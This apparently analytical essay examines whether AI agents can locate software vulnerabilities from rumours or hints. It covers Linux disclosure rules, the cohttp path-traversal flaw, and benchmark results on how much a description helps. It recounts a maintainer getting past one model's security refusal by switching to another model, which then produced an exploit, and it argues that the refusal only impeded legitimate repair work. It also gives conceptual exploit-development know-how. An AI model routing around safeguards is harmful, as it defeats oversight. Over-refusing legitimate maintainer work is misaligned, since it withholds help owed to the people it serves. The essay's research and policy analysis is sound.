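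The figures also leave out anyone who found a bug and did not report it. Anand asked how many others had also found a flaw and stayed quiet if ten honest researchers had found it. Nobody knows, but the number is probably not always zero.

Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, wanted to abandon secrecy for most of these bugs. In a message that Tarreau quotes, he argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is by definition not secret, and proposed a rule that such bugs are public. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". He wanted an exception for people who had worked hard with their tools to find something unusual, but admitted that most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional. Zijlstra (2026) suggested deciding by effort, using the private list if someone had built a full exploit and working in public otherwise. According to Tarreau,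 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who handles many of the kernel's security reports, wrote that after two months of duplicates he would "violently agree" with Torvalds.

The developers adopted a rule close to what Torvalds wanted. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to identify a bug must treat it as public, on the grounds that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should still not publish the reproducer, a program that triggers the bug. On 17 May Torvalds pointed developers to the new rule and complained that duplicate reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

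The public report describes the flaw even without the reproducer. Withholding the reproducer makes sense if it is hard to write an exploit from that description, but an agent that can do so may not need the reproducer. The rule therefore protects users mainly by speeding up the repair.

### Kaufman's argument about both cultures

The day after Dirty Frag became public, Jeff Kaufman argued in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) that AI was undermining two ways of handling vulnerabilities. One is coordinated disclosure, often with a 90-day embargo. The other, common in Linux, is to fix the bug publicly without drawing attention to it, and rely on nobody noticing the fix among all the other changes.

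Quiet security fixes are now more likely to be noticed because someone can ask a model to examine every change as it comes in. There are also more security fixes to find, so a search through the changes succeeds more often. Kaufman tested this on the Dirty Frag patch with Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Given the change's identifier, all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the altered lines, Gemini rated it as certainly a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one and Claude as probably not one.

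Kaufman warned readers not to put much weight on this test, since he ran each model once and included no harmless patches for comparison. A model that called every change a security fix would also have passed. But an attacker doesn't need a very accurate model. If 1,000 changes arrive in a week and ten fix serious flaws, a model that flags all ten and 5% of the rest leaves the attacker about 60 to read. The model would do roughly what Spengler did for SiCk, less precisely but for every change.

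Anand has shown that AI can also help with the next step. He took the patches for several flaws in React, a popular framework for building websites, and had a working exploit after 30 minutes with a language model. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced people days. His account is better evidence of what AI can do with a patch than either Linux case, because he describes using AI.

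Kaufman argues that long embargoes are in danger for a different reason: so many groups now search the same software with AI that another group is likely to find the same flaw. His example is Kuan-Ting Chen, who independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim. But Kaufman does not show that either of them used AI. Xint Code had only just published Copy Fail, which pointed Linux researchers towards flaws of the same kind. Two good researchers following it up could easily have reported the same flaw within hours of each other without AI, much as several groups found Meltdown by building on the same earlier papers.

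Chen's report and SiCk's exploit expose different weaknesses of an embargo. Chen found the flaw without the patch, when a related flaw was already public, while SiCk had the patch, which someone else had pointed out. Neither started out knowing only that someone had found a flaw in Linux. By May, that knowledge would have helped very little, because the kernel's developers were receiving so many reports that anyone could have guessed as much.

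The duplicates count against the idea that agents start looking for a bug because of a rumour. If several people with the same tools independently find a bug on the same day, keeping its existence secret will not stop the next person from finding it. Kaufman concluded that embargoes should be very short and get shorter over time, and he expected AI to help defenders produce fixes fast enough to make a short embargo useful.

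## The OCaml web library bug of August 2026

Three months after Dirty Frag, Anil Madhavapeddy helped fix a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. His claim that a rumour is enough is based mainly on what he saw during that repair. On Mastodon, Madhavapeddy (2026) mentioned several recent security problems in open-source software, but the cohttp flaw is the only one he described step by step.

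### From the report to the probes

A web server that shares files should share only those in one chosen folder. In a path traversal attack, someone sends a web address that points to files outside that folder. Servers prevent this by normalising the address, which includes removing any part that means "go up one folder". They also have to decode the address, because it can contain characters in coded form. According to OCaml's advisory, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), cohttp normalised addresses before decoding them, so it didn't remove a coded "go up one folder" part. The advisory lists releases as far back as version 0.9.1 as vulnerable.

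Sapphire Livingstone found the flaw with Anthropic's model Claude Fable and reported it privately. Madhavapeddy heard of it through Jane Street, a trading firm that uses OCaml. Before studying the patch in detail, he asked Fable to examine the affected code for problems with path normalisation, to see what else was wrong with it. Fable refused. He attributed the refusal to its security block, since he had no access to Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its models to secure their software. He then used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model, which "independently turned up several related issues". His agent also wrote an exploit and tried it on a server on his own machine, all in under a minute.

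After discussing possible fixes with the reporter, Madhavapeddy "quietly" proposed a patch in cohttp's public repository, where more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that attempted encoded path traversal. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public repositories.

The public record gives these dates for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
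| 11 August | The OCaml security team receives the report |
| 14 August | The proposed patch becomes public |
| 20 August | The developers release the repaired version, 6.3.0 |
| 22 August | Madhavapeddy publishes his post |
| 29 August | The flaw appears in the CVE catalogue |

The record agrees with his account except on the date of the fix. In his post of 22 August he wrote that he released it "today", but the date in the advisory is 20 August. The difference doesn't affect his argument. The advisory doesn't mention the probes, but if they came ten minutes after the proposal, they came on 14 August.

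The flaw was private for three days, and Madhavapeddy reports no attack in that time. The patch was then public for six days before users could install a repaired release, and the probes came at the start of those six days. A usual embargo would have kept the patch private until the release. The case is therefore a better argument against repairing a serious flaw in public, as Linux developers often do, than against embargoes.

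### How much the agent already had

Madhavapeddy had received Livingstone's report, so he knew where to send his agent and what to ask for. The flaw came from normalising and decoding in the wrong order, and he mentioned normalisation in his request. Someone who had heard only that cohttp had a security problem would not have known to mention it.

The code was also very short, with the flaw in a seven-line source file in OCaml's *cohttp* package. In the function's documentation, the developers said it would strip out the instructions to climb "so that the request will not escape the docroot" (the chosen folder). An agent looking at this file therefore had a plain statement of what the seven lines should do. Many competent programmers could probably have found the mistake with the same hint, though perhaps not as fast.

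It isn't certain that the agent found the reported flaw, because the related issues it found may not include it. The release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026), credits Madhavapeddy and Livingstone with the main repair, and Madhavapeddy alone with several other changes to how paths are handled. One of these changes concerns addresses with doubled slashes, and another adds a function for servers that use a page's path to decide who may see it. These changes may address the related issues that DeepSeek found, although the announcement doesn't give their origin. Still, Madhavapeddy says in his introduction that his agents could find "the exploit", and with so little code to search, they probably found the reported flaw as well.

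The time of under a minute covers only the exploit, and he doesn't say how long the search before it took. An exploit for path traversal can be a single web address, so anybody who understands the flaw can write one quickly, whereas the exploits for the Linux kernel in May took real skill. A path traversal exploit is also easy to check, because it works if the server returns a file from outside the folder. Many logic bugs have no such test, so an agent that did well on cohttp might do much worse on a flaw whose effects are harder to see.

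The case is important despite these qualifications, because a maintainer with a rough description of a flaw and an openly available model got a working exploit at what must have been a trivial cost. He is an expert, but his request was simple, and an outsider who had heard "cohttp has a problem with path normalisation" could have typed it. Fable's refusal would not have protected anyone from that outsider, and in this case it only led the maintainer to use a different model.

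A bare rumour might also have helped by pointing an attacker to cohttp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming language has 4,000 libraries and an agent can search each one for $5. The rumour would cut the cost of the search from $20,000 to $5. For a small and rather obscure library, knowing where to look could be most of a rumour's value. Madhavapeddy didn't test this, because he already knew which library to search.

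He also reports no run without the hint. The nearest thing to one is the original discovery, which Livingstone made with Fable before any report of the flaw existed. Neither the post nor the advisory mentions an earlier hint. JuliaLang's *JLSEC 2026 612* (2026) describes a very similar flaw in a web library for the language Julia, reported the same year through Anthropic's programme for disclosing vulnerabilities. That flaw also involved coded characters that let a request escape from the shared folder. A report made through that programme seems more likely to have come from a broad search than from gossip about an OCaml library.

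Madhavapeddy's later writing also fits this reading. According to a late September summary in his *Notes*, a tool called Scrutineer "continues to find security fixes galore". Two months later, in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* (2026), he wrote that decades of human-written code were turning out to be full of bugs. If so, an agent looking for a rumoured bug in almost any library has a fair chance of finding some bug, whether or not the rumour is true.

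### Whether the probes were a response to the patch

The probes are the more alarming part of the story, but at most they show that attackers now read patches within minutes. They don't show that a rumour of a bug is enough to find it.

The requests might also have had nothing to do with the patch. Path traversal has been a problem for web servers since the beginning, as georgevreilly (2021) wrote in *Path Traversal Attacks*. The post responded to a flaw in Apache, one of the most widely used web servers, that also involved encoded characters. People who scan the internet for old weaknesses have had good reason to send such requests for years, and they can do so without knowing what software a site runs.

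Madhavapeddy calls the requests the "exact bug pattern" but doesn't say how many like them his website receives on an ordinary day, so it is hard to tell whether their timing was a coincidence. If such requests arrive at random, once a day on average, the chance of at least one in any given ten minutes is about 0.7%, and a probe right after the patch would be an unlikely coincidence. The chance rises to about 15% at one an hour and about 63% at six an hour. He may also have looked at his logs more closely than usual because he had just published a security patch.

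He presumably knows what his logs normally look like, so his finding the timing remarkable is some evidence that the proposal prompted the probes. An attacker who saw the proposal could also have guessed that a cohttp maintainer's own website might run cohttp. It would help to count similar requests over the previous month and to check an unrelated server's logs for the same ten minutes, but he doesn't report doing either. He also doesn't report that any of the probes succeeded.

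His explanation is at least technically plausible. In the online discussion of his post, a programmer who had built a tool to watch code changes for unannounced security fixes said that recent models identify them quite reliably. Jeff Kaufman's small test on the Dirty Frag patch also suggests that models can recognize such fixes. An attacker could run such a tool continuously, and ten minutes would be plenty of time for it to read a short patch and send a request.

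### Why he thinks embargoes no longer buy time

An embargo protects users only if attackers can't do much without the details. Madhavapeddy argues that agents have undermined this assumption because they need only a rough direction and can do the rest of the research themselves. Such a direction can easily leak, and his examples include a question on a mailing list and an odd change in a forgotten branch of a repository. He thinks one person looking into a type of flaw can be enough to alert somebody else's agent. People under an embargo could reveal a direction without noticing that they had broken the embargo.

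Meanwhile, he argues, repairs have not become faster. He cites a May 2026 paper by Pesoli and colleagues, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, which identifies the bottleneck as defenders' capacity to fix the vulnerabilities people find. He says this capacity is not growing because many maintainers lack access to the most capable agents, and because writing a patch that breaks nothing takes more work than writing an exploit.

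The cohttp repair strongly supports this second part of his argument. His agent wrote an exploit in under a minute, while the release took nine days and the advisory credits six people for handling the flaw. Unlike an attacker, the developers also had to protect programs that already used the library. They left the new normalising function off by default because existing code might depend on the old behaviour, and asked programmers to add it where they needed it.

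The release didn't end the exposure either. The CVE entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), appeared nine days after the release and rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), all the cohttp packages in that Linux distribution were still vulnerable after the entry appeared.

The first part of the argument is less well supported. In the experiment he cites, an agent exploited 87% of a set of vulnerabilities when given a description of each and 7% without one, but a question on a mailing list usually contains far less than such a description. A leaked clue also has to reach someone who recognises it. Jann Horn's proposed patch for the flaw that Qualys later reported was on a public list for more than five years before anyone is known to have used it. Agents make it much easier to watch for such clues, but Madhavapeddy gives no example of an attacker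 who spotted one during an embargo.

His conclusion could be right even if this part is wrong, since Livingstone apparently found the flaw without any direction. The remedy would change, though, because being more careful about hints would help against attackers who follow them but not against those who search everything.

### What other maintainers reported

Nick Craig-Wood wrote in a reply to Madhavapeddy's post that rclone had received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in one month, about 240 times the earlier rate. He estimated that about 75% of the new reports contained something that needed attention, which would mean about 30 real problems in a month.

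Handling them took a huge amount of his time, even with AI tools. The code-hosting service GitHub, which used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days, was taking three to four weeks, so he had to publish releases with the number still pending. He considered putting fixes straight into the public code instead of keeping a dozen of them on separate branches until the next release, but decided to keep the existing process for now. He hoped the reports would stop, because the flaws now needed increasingly unlikely configurations. In October, rclone's developers fixed ten more flaws in one release, and the worst again let an outsider reach beyond the shared folder, according to the website TrustList.

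Willison (2026) took the figures as confirmation that rclone was "seeing this problem", the one described in Madhavapeddy's post. The figures are weak evidence of this, because Craig-Wood was counting private reports from people who wanted the flaws fixed, and he doesn't mention rumours or attacks.

By contrast, the data-transfer tool curl received few vulnerability reports that August. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had stopped accepting reports for a month and expected an avalanche when he resumed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* on 8 August that he got seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw of low severity. On 23 August, the day after Madhavapeddy's post, he described the flow of reports as rather slow, with no new flaws confirmed since the week before. By late October, about ten reports were arriving a day, and Stenberg had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities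 waiting. His team decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from then on.

Maintainers of other software also received duplicate reports. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) describes 20 to 40 reports arriving a week, almost all written by AI, and usually three to five duplicates. The load clearly varied a lot between projects and from month to month, so we can't safely generalize from rclone or curl in August to open-source software as a whole.

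### The sceptics in the discussion

Some of the programmers who replied to Madhavapeddy thought he was describing an old practice. One wrote that working out an exploit from a patch or a few overheard words is as old as vulnerability research, but that AI had mainly increased the number of people who can do it, and that attackers could now go after targets that were previously not worth the effort. Another replied that this work used to take days or weeks and now takes minutes or hours when fully automated. Pieter de Boer's reconstruction of the DNS flaw in 2008 fits both views, since he needed only a hint, but also 51 hours and unusual skill.

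At least one reader thought Madhavapeddy had understated the change. This person claimed to have used the three- or four-sentence abstract of a talk to find critical vulnerabilities of the type it described. Such an abstract is closer to a rumour than anything in the cohttp case, but the reader named neither the talk nor the software, so nobody can check how much the abstract revealed.

The most useful objection came from a reader who wondered how often Claude would succeed if someone told it about a made-up flaw. The reader guessed that an agent told that a package contains a path traversal flaw would probably have a good chance of finding one, even if the rumour was false. In that case, the confident instruction to look for one type of flaw would be what helped the agent, and it wouldn't matter whether someone had already found one. Testing this would require comparing true hints, false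 hints and no hints on the same code, which nobody in the discussion had done.

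## Experiments that measure what a hint is worth

Since 2024, several research groups have had an AI agent search the same software for vulnerabilities twice, once with a description of each one and once without, and compared how often it succeeded.

### The experiment behind the 87% figure

In the early experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software and gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 five attempts at each. The agent had a web browser, a terminal and web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

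In a sample this small, one extra success raises the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true success rates that fit the data, are about 60% to 98% with the descriptions and almost zero to 32% without them. The descriptions clearly helped, but the real difference could be much smaller than 80 points.

Without descriptions, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so finding the flaw was not the only difficulty. Fang and colleagues noticed that it usually picked one kind of attack and kept trying variations of it instead of switching to another kind. A better-designed agent might therefore have closed part of the gap without a hint.

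A CVE description contains far more than a rumour does. It usually names the affected program and versions, the kind of flaw, and what an attacker can do with it. The agent without descriptions still knew what to attack and that it was supposed to find a way in, so its position was much closer to that of someone who has heard only that a program has a serious flaw. The 7% success rate without descriptions is therefore a better rough estimate of what an agent could do with a rumour in 2024 than the 87% with them.

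### Tests with several levels of information

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, used a hundred times as many vulnerabilities, 1,507 from 188 projects. Google's automatic testing service had found all of them, and developers had since repaired them. An agent succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. The test has four levels:

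- At level 0, the agent has only the code.
- At level 1, it also has a short description, typically about 24 words, with information such as the flaw's approximate location, type and cause.
- At level 2, it also has a record of where in the code the program crashed.
- At level 3, it also has the patch and the repaired code.

An agent running on GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and far more at levels 2 and 3. Of the 142 vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, it reproduced eight with a description and five without, though these numbers are too small to show much.

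Wang and colleagues also had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any vulnerability. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-5, the stronger model, found 22. GPT-5 therefore rediscovered four of GPT-4.1's seven without a hint and found 18 that GPT-4.1 had missed.

The CyberGym flaws are memory-handling mistakes, which tools can detect automatically. Many flaws in web software, like the one in cohttp, are of other kinds. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications and tested three agents on them, all running on GPT-4o, with up to five attempts. The results section reports a best success rate of 13% without a description of the vulnerability and 25% with one. The introduction, however, gives 13% as the best rate with a description, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

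Their descriptions again contained much more than a rumour would. For example, the description for a WordPress plugin for online courses includes the affected versions, the cause (several functions don't check the user's permissions), and the effect (outsiders can change or delete data).

One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions because it sometimes found easier flaws than the ones described. A hint can evidently lead an agent to pursue a hard flaw when an easier one would be enough for an attacker who only wants to get in.

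Most leaked hints would fall somewhere between a full description and nothing. *BountyBench* (2025), a test based on 40 flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, gives partial hints in two conditions. In one, the agent learns the type of flaw, and in the other it also gets the title of the original report. The second condition is the relevant one for rumours, because a title implies that somebody has already found the flaw. For the same reason, the researchers did not calculate the economic value of success in that condition.

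### Whether the gap has shrunk

Some of the CyberGym researchers later published a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), that gives agents no description of the flaw. Agents had to find a flaw, demonstrate it with a crash and repair it, with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task. Across 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% and went on to produce a valid repair in 65.9%. In 22.2%, the repair also fixed the flaw the researchers had built the task around. In the original CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the intended flaws from the code alone. The two tests score success differently, but agents had clearly become much better at working without a description.

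So an attacker who hears that a program has a flaw and sends such an agent to look for it is about three times as likely to find some flaw as to find the rumoured one. A reader of Madhavapeddy's post suspected that a false rumour would often lead to a real flaw too, and this result supports that suspicion.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, tested four open models on a revised version of the 40 web vulnerabilities, with and without descriptions. They first used a simple agent, then one that rewrites its own instructions and tools after a failed attempt. Each agent had up to 16 attempts per vulnerability. The table gives each agent's average across the four models, next to the earlier results.

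| Agent and vulnerabilities | Without description | With description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 vulnerabilities (2024) | 7% | 87% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, 1,507 memory flaws (2025) | 3.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Best GPT-4o results, 40 web flaws (2025) | 13% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Four open models, simple agent, 40 web flaws (2026) | 16.9% | 30.6% | 1.8 |
| The same models, self-revising agent (2026) | 30.6% | 37.5% | 1.2 |

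The fall in the ratio from 13 to 1.2 exaggerates the trend, because the tests use different vulnerabilities, numbers of attempts and definitions of success. The ratio of 13 also depends on a single success without a description of the vulnerability, and a second such success would have cut it to 6.5.

The last two rows are directly comparable because they use the same models and vulnerabilities. Between them, the gap halves from about 14 points to 7. On average, the better agent did as well without descriptions as the simple agent did with them. For Qwen3-235B, the gap disappeared, with a score of 32.5% either way. But there were only 40 vulnerabilities, so each one changes a model's score by 2.5 points, and the results for single models are rough.

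Finding the flaw is still the hard part. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an input that triggered the flaw and the crash record, it produced a working repair in 87.1% of tasks. A description of the flaw probably helps the strongest models of late 2026 less than it helps weaker ones, but there seems to be no published comparison of their results with and without one.

If an agent does almost as well without a description, an attacker needs little more than the program's name, which a rumour can supply. A shrinking gap supports Madhavapeddy's claim in this respect. It also weakens the claim, because someone who happens to search the same program without hearing a rumour will do just as well.

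### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The security company AISLE then tried smaller, cheaper models on some of the same flaws. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie mentioned AISLE's results when they questioned how much of an advance Mythos was.

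AISLE gave eight models the code containing two of the flaws. All eight identified the simpler flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one model fully identified the flaw in OpenBSD. The models had a lot of help because they saw only a small piece of the relevant code, and the OpenBSD question also mentioned the operation that goes wrong. Mythos had started with a whole program and a request that amounted to "find a vulnerability".

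Semgrep, another security company, tested several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with less help. It gave them the two files that contained the flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. They mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function, a small block of code within the file. AISLE later used software to narrow the search automatically, and a small model then found the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, has not reported the same success with the OpenBSD flaw.

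Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that pointing a model at the right code removes so much of the work because the model may be able to recognise a flaw once it has the right files, yet need many failed runs to find them. ("Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and repairing flaws.) They therefore want researchers to measure how much time and money an agent spends before it reaches the flaw unguided.

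This is a strong objection to using AISLE's tests as evidence that small models can match Mythos, but the tests are still useful evidence about hints. They suggest that a leak naming the function and the kind of flaw could let someone with a cheap model find a simple vulnerability that would otherwise take a much better model. For a subtle vulnerability like the one in OpenBSD, most of the models failed even with hints that detailed.

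False alarms make such tests harder to interpret. Schneier and Lie point out that some models that detect nearly every real flaw also report plausible flaws in code that has already been fixed. Such a model would do well on a test that contained only vulnerable code, like Kaufman's test of the Dirty Frag patch, but it would be much less help to someone trying to find out whether a rumour was true.

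### What a reproduction costs

Reproducing a vulnerability from a description is cheap. Fang and colleagues paid an average of $3.52 per attempt, and 40% of attempts succeeded, so each success cost $8.80 on average, including the failed attempts. They estimated that a human expert would cost $25. Running a model on all of CyberGym with descriptions cost about $3,000 in 2025, or roughly $21 for each of the 141 vulnerabilities that GPT-4.1 reproduced.

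Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to set up each vulnerable application and reproduce its exploit, while their agents cost at most $1.70 per task.

The descriptions cut the cost per exploited vulnerability in the 2024 experiment from about $264 to about $20, assuming an attempt cost the same with and without them. Five attempts at each of 15 vulnerabilities cost about $264 in total, at $3.52 per attempt. These attempts exploited 13 vulnerabilities with descriptions and one without.

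By 2026, the cost of finding and repairing a flaw without a description had fallen too. With a limit of $10 per task and a success rate of 22.2%, GPT-5.4 cost at most about $45 per intended flaw found and repaired. But the researchers had chosen programs that contained a flaw of the right kind, and someone searching without that assurance would also pay to search programs without one.

The cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw understates the cost of the search. Pesoli and colleagues note that this run cost less than $50, but it was one of 1,000 that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. The runs also produced "several dozen" other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833. A hint that led straight to the flaw could have saved most of the $20,000, while a rumour that the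 flaw existed would have saved little, because the searcher would still have had to do the runs.

These prices don't include the time people spend checking what the agents report. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for vulnerabilities, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 of them turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking this many reports could cost between $5,600 and $56,000. Unlike a maintainer, an attacker can skip some of this work by trying each exploit.

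### Why attack statistics don't answer the question

Madhavapeddy also relied on evidence from real attacks. That evidence shows how quickly attackers act, but nobody can rerun the attacks to see how the attackers would have done without the information they had.

The mean time to exploit of minus seven days in M-Trends 2026 is also weak evidence because a few extreme cases can dominate a mean. Suppose attackers exploit nine vulnerabilities five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is then minus seven days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. A count is more informative. Pesoli and colleagues cite a report by the security company VulnCheck on 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, and the first known attack on each of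 the others came later.

The attacks are also a small and unusual sample. By the end of 2025, VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities added to the CVE catalogue that year. Attackers choose vulnerabilities that are useful or easy to exploit, so we can learn little about the other 99% from the speed of these attacks.

The attackers in the marimo and Langflow cases had an advisory, which puts them at about level 1 of CyberGym. Himanshu Anand had more information for his 30-minute React exploit, because he started from the patches. He has also worked in security for more than ten years, according to The Decoder. His 30 minutes doesn't show how long he would have needed if he had known only that React had a flaw.

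### An existence hint on its own

None of these studies compares agents that know a flaw exists with agents that don't. Even agents given no description of the flaw are told to find or exploit one, and they search programs that the researchers chose because they contain one, so they already have something close to a hint that a flaw exists.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) compares a neutral request to check code with a weak suggestion that the code may contain vulnerabilities. It tests how wording biases a model's judgement of individual files, not how much a rumour helps someone searching a whole program.

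Knowing that a flaw exists should mainly affect how long someone keeps searching, and the experiments give some idea of how much persistence helps. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the simple agent without descriptions exploited about 15% of the vulnerabilities when given one attempt and only about 17% when given 16. With descriptions, the extra attempts raised its success rate from about 19% to 31%. Shi and colleagues likewise found that an agent that had failed once usually failed again, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Feedback on why the first attempt had failed helped somewhat.

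Spending more on a single search helped much more than repeating the same search. GPT-5.2-Codex found and repaired some flaw in 4.4% of tasks with a $1 budget and in 20.7% with $10. A rumour could therefore make a large difference if it persuades someone to pay for a longer search, but probably not if it only persuades them to run the same search again.

The closest thing to a large test in mathematics is *OpenFrontiers*, by Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026). They collected 110 research problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, and tried seven agents on a selection that included 40 of them. Without outside sources, the agents proved between zero and seven of the 40. With web access they proved up to 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. The comparison therefore shows how much it helps to have the proof, which gives an agent far more information than a rumour that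 one exists.

The agents also tended to give up on hard problems before their time ran out. Telling them that a solution exists might have made them persist, but the test didn't measure this because it compared different kinds of access to sources.

The closest evidence on existence hints in mathematics is a single anecdote. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to produce the same result. The essay *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the transcript contains very few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one of them.

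Succeeding with such a small hint is impressive, but the word "disproof" revealed that the conjecture was false, not just that a result existed. This was especially valuable because Erdős had expected the conjecture to be true. The essay doesn't mention running the same model without the hint, so the model might have succeeded anyway. The title alludes to this possibility through Disney's Dumbo, an elephant who can fly without the magic feather he believes he needs.

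The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the difficulty of a proof by the sequence of hints someone would need to find it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), he considers the possibility that AI cannot yet find proofs that need a long sequence, though he doubts that this limit would last. If disproving the unit distance conjecture took only a few hints, the news that it was false may have been a large share of them. Similar news would help much less with a proof that needs twenty hints.

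## The Navier–Stokes proof and the rumour that preceded it

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It set its agents to work on all the problems still open, and four days later they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The rumour was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, whose work was behind it, had proved a related result about simpler equations, so they had no Navier–Stokes solution for OpenAI to reproduce. Even so, the case is the best record of what a rumour can lead to in mathematics, because both sides published dated accounts.

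### Whether a fluid can reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes from moment to moment. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, write the main one as

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f

where u is the velocity, t the time and p the pressure. The second term appears because a moving fluid carries its own motion along with it. The term Δu stands for viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed, and f is any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations, which are easier to work with.

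Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blowup. A speed that doubles every second becomes enormous but never infinite. But a speed v that starts at 1 and grows at the rate v² equals 1/(1 − t) after t seconds, so it reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99 seconds, and has no finite value at one second. The second term of the equation can make the fluid's speed grow in roughly this way, while viscosity works against it. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup means the equations have stopped describing the fluid correctly.

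The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prize for any of four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D require finding a flow that breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one that repeats periodically in every direction. A and C could both be true, since a fluid might break down only when an outside force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D, so its proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

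The solver may choose the force, which gives them a good deal of freedom. They can invent a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. The leftover usually becomes infinite too, which the problem does not allow, so the hard part is to find a flow whose enormous terms cancel almost exactly.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had worked on such constructions for years, using a part of the problem that Scientific American describes as often overlooked. They stacked infinitely many smooth flows, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, and by 2023 they had a blowup of the Euler equations. The remaining problem was to make the rough force in their construction smooth. All this work was public, and the reference list of *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation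 without forcing* (2026) includes four of their papers from 2023 to 2026. The latest is about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity.

### Two projects and a garbled rumour

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this programme about a year before the rumour, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The two sides' accounts give these dates for 2026:

| Date | Event |
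|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They finish checking the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins to train a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and decides to try the open Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
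| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster twice |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof |

In his email of 3 September, Buckmaster wrote that a rumour about Anthropic was spreading and probably concerned him. He added that he and Alpöge were working privately and would publish soon. By his account, the OpenAI mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. OpenAI pressed for an earlier call, and on 6 September he learned that OpenAI had a proof.

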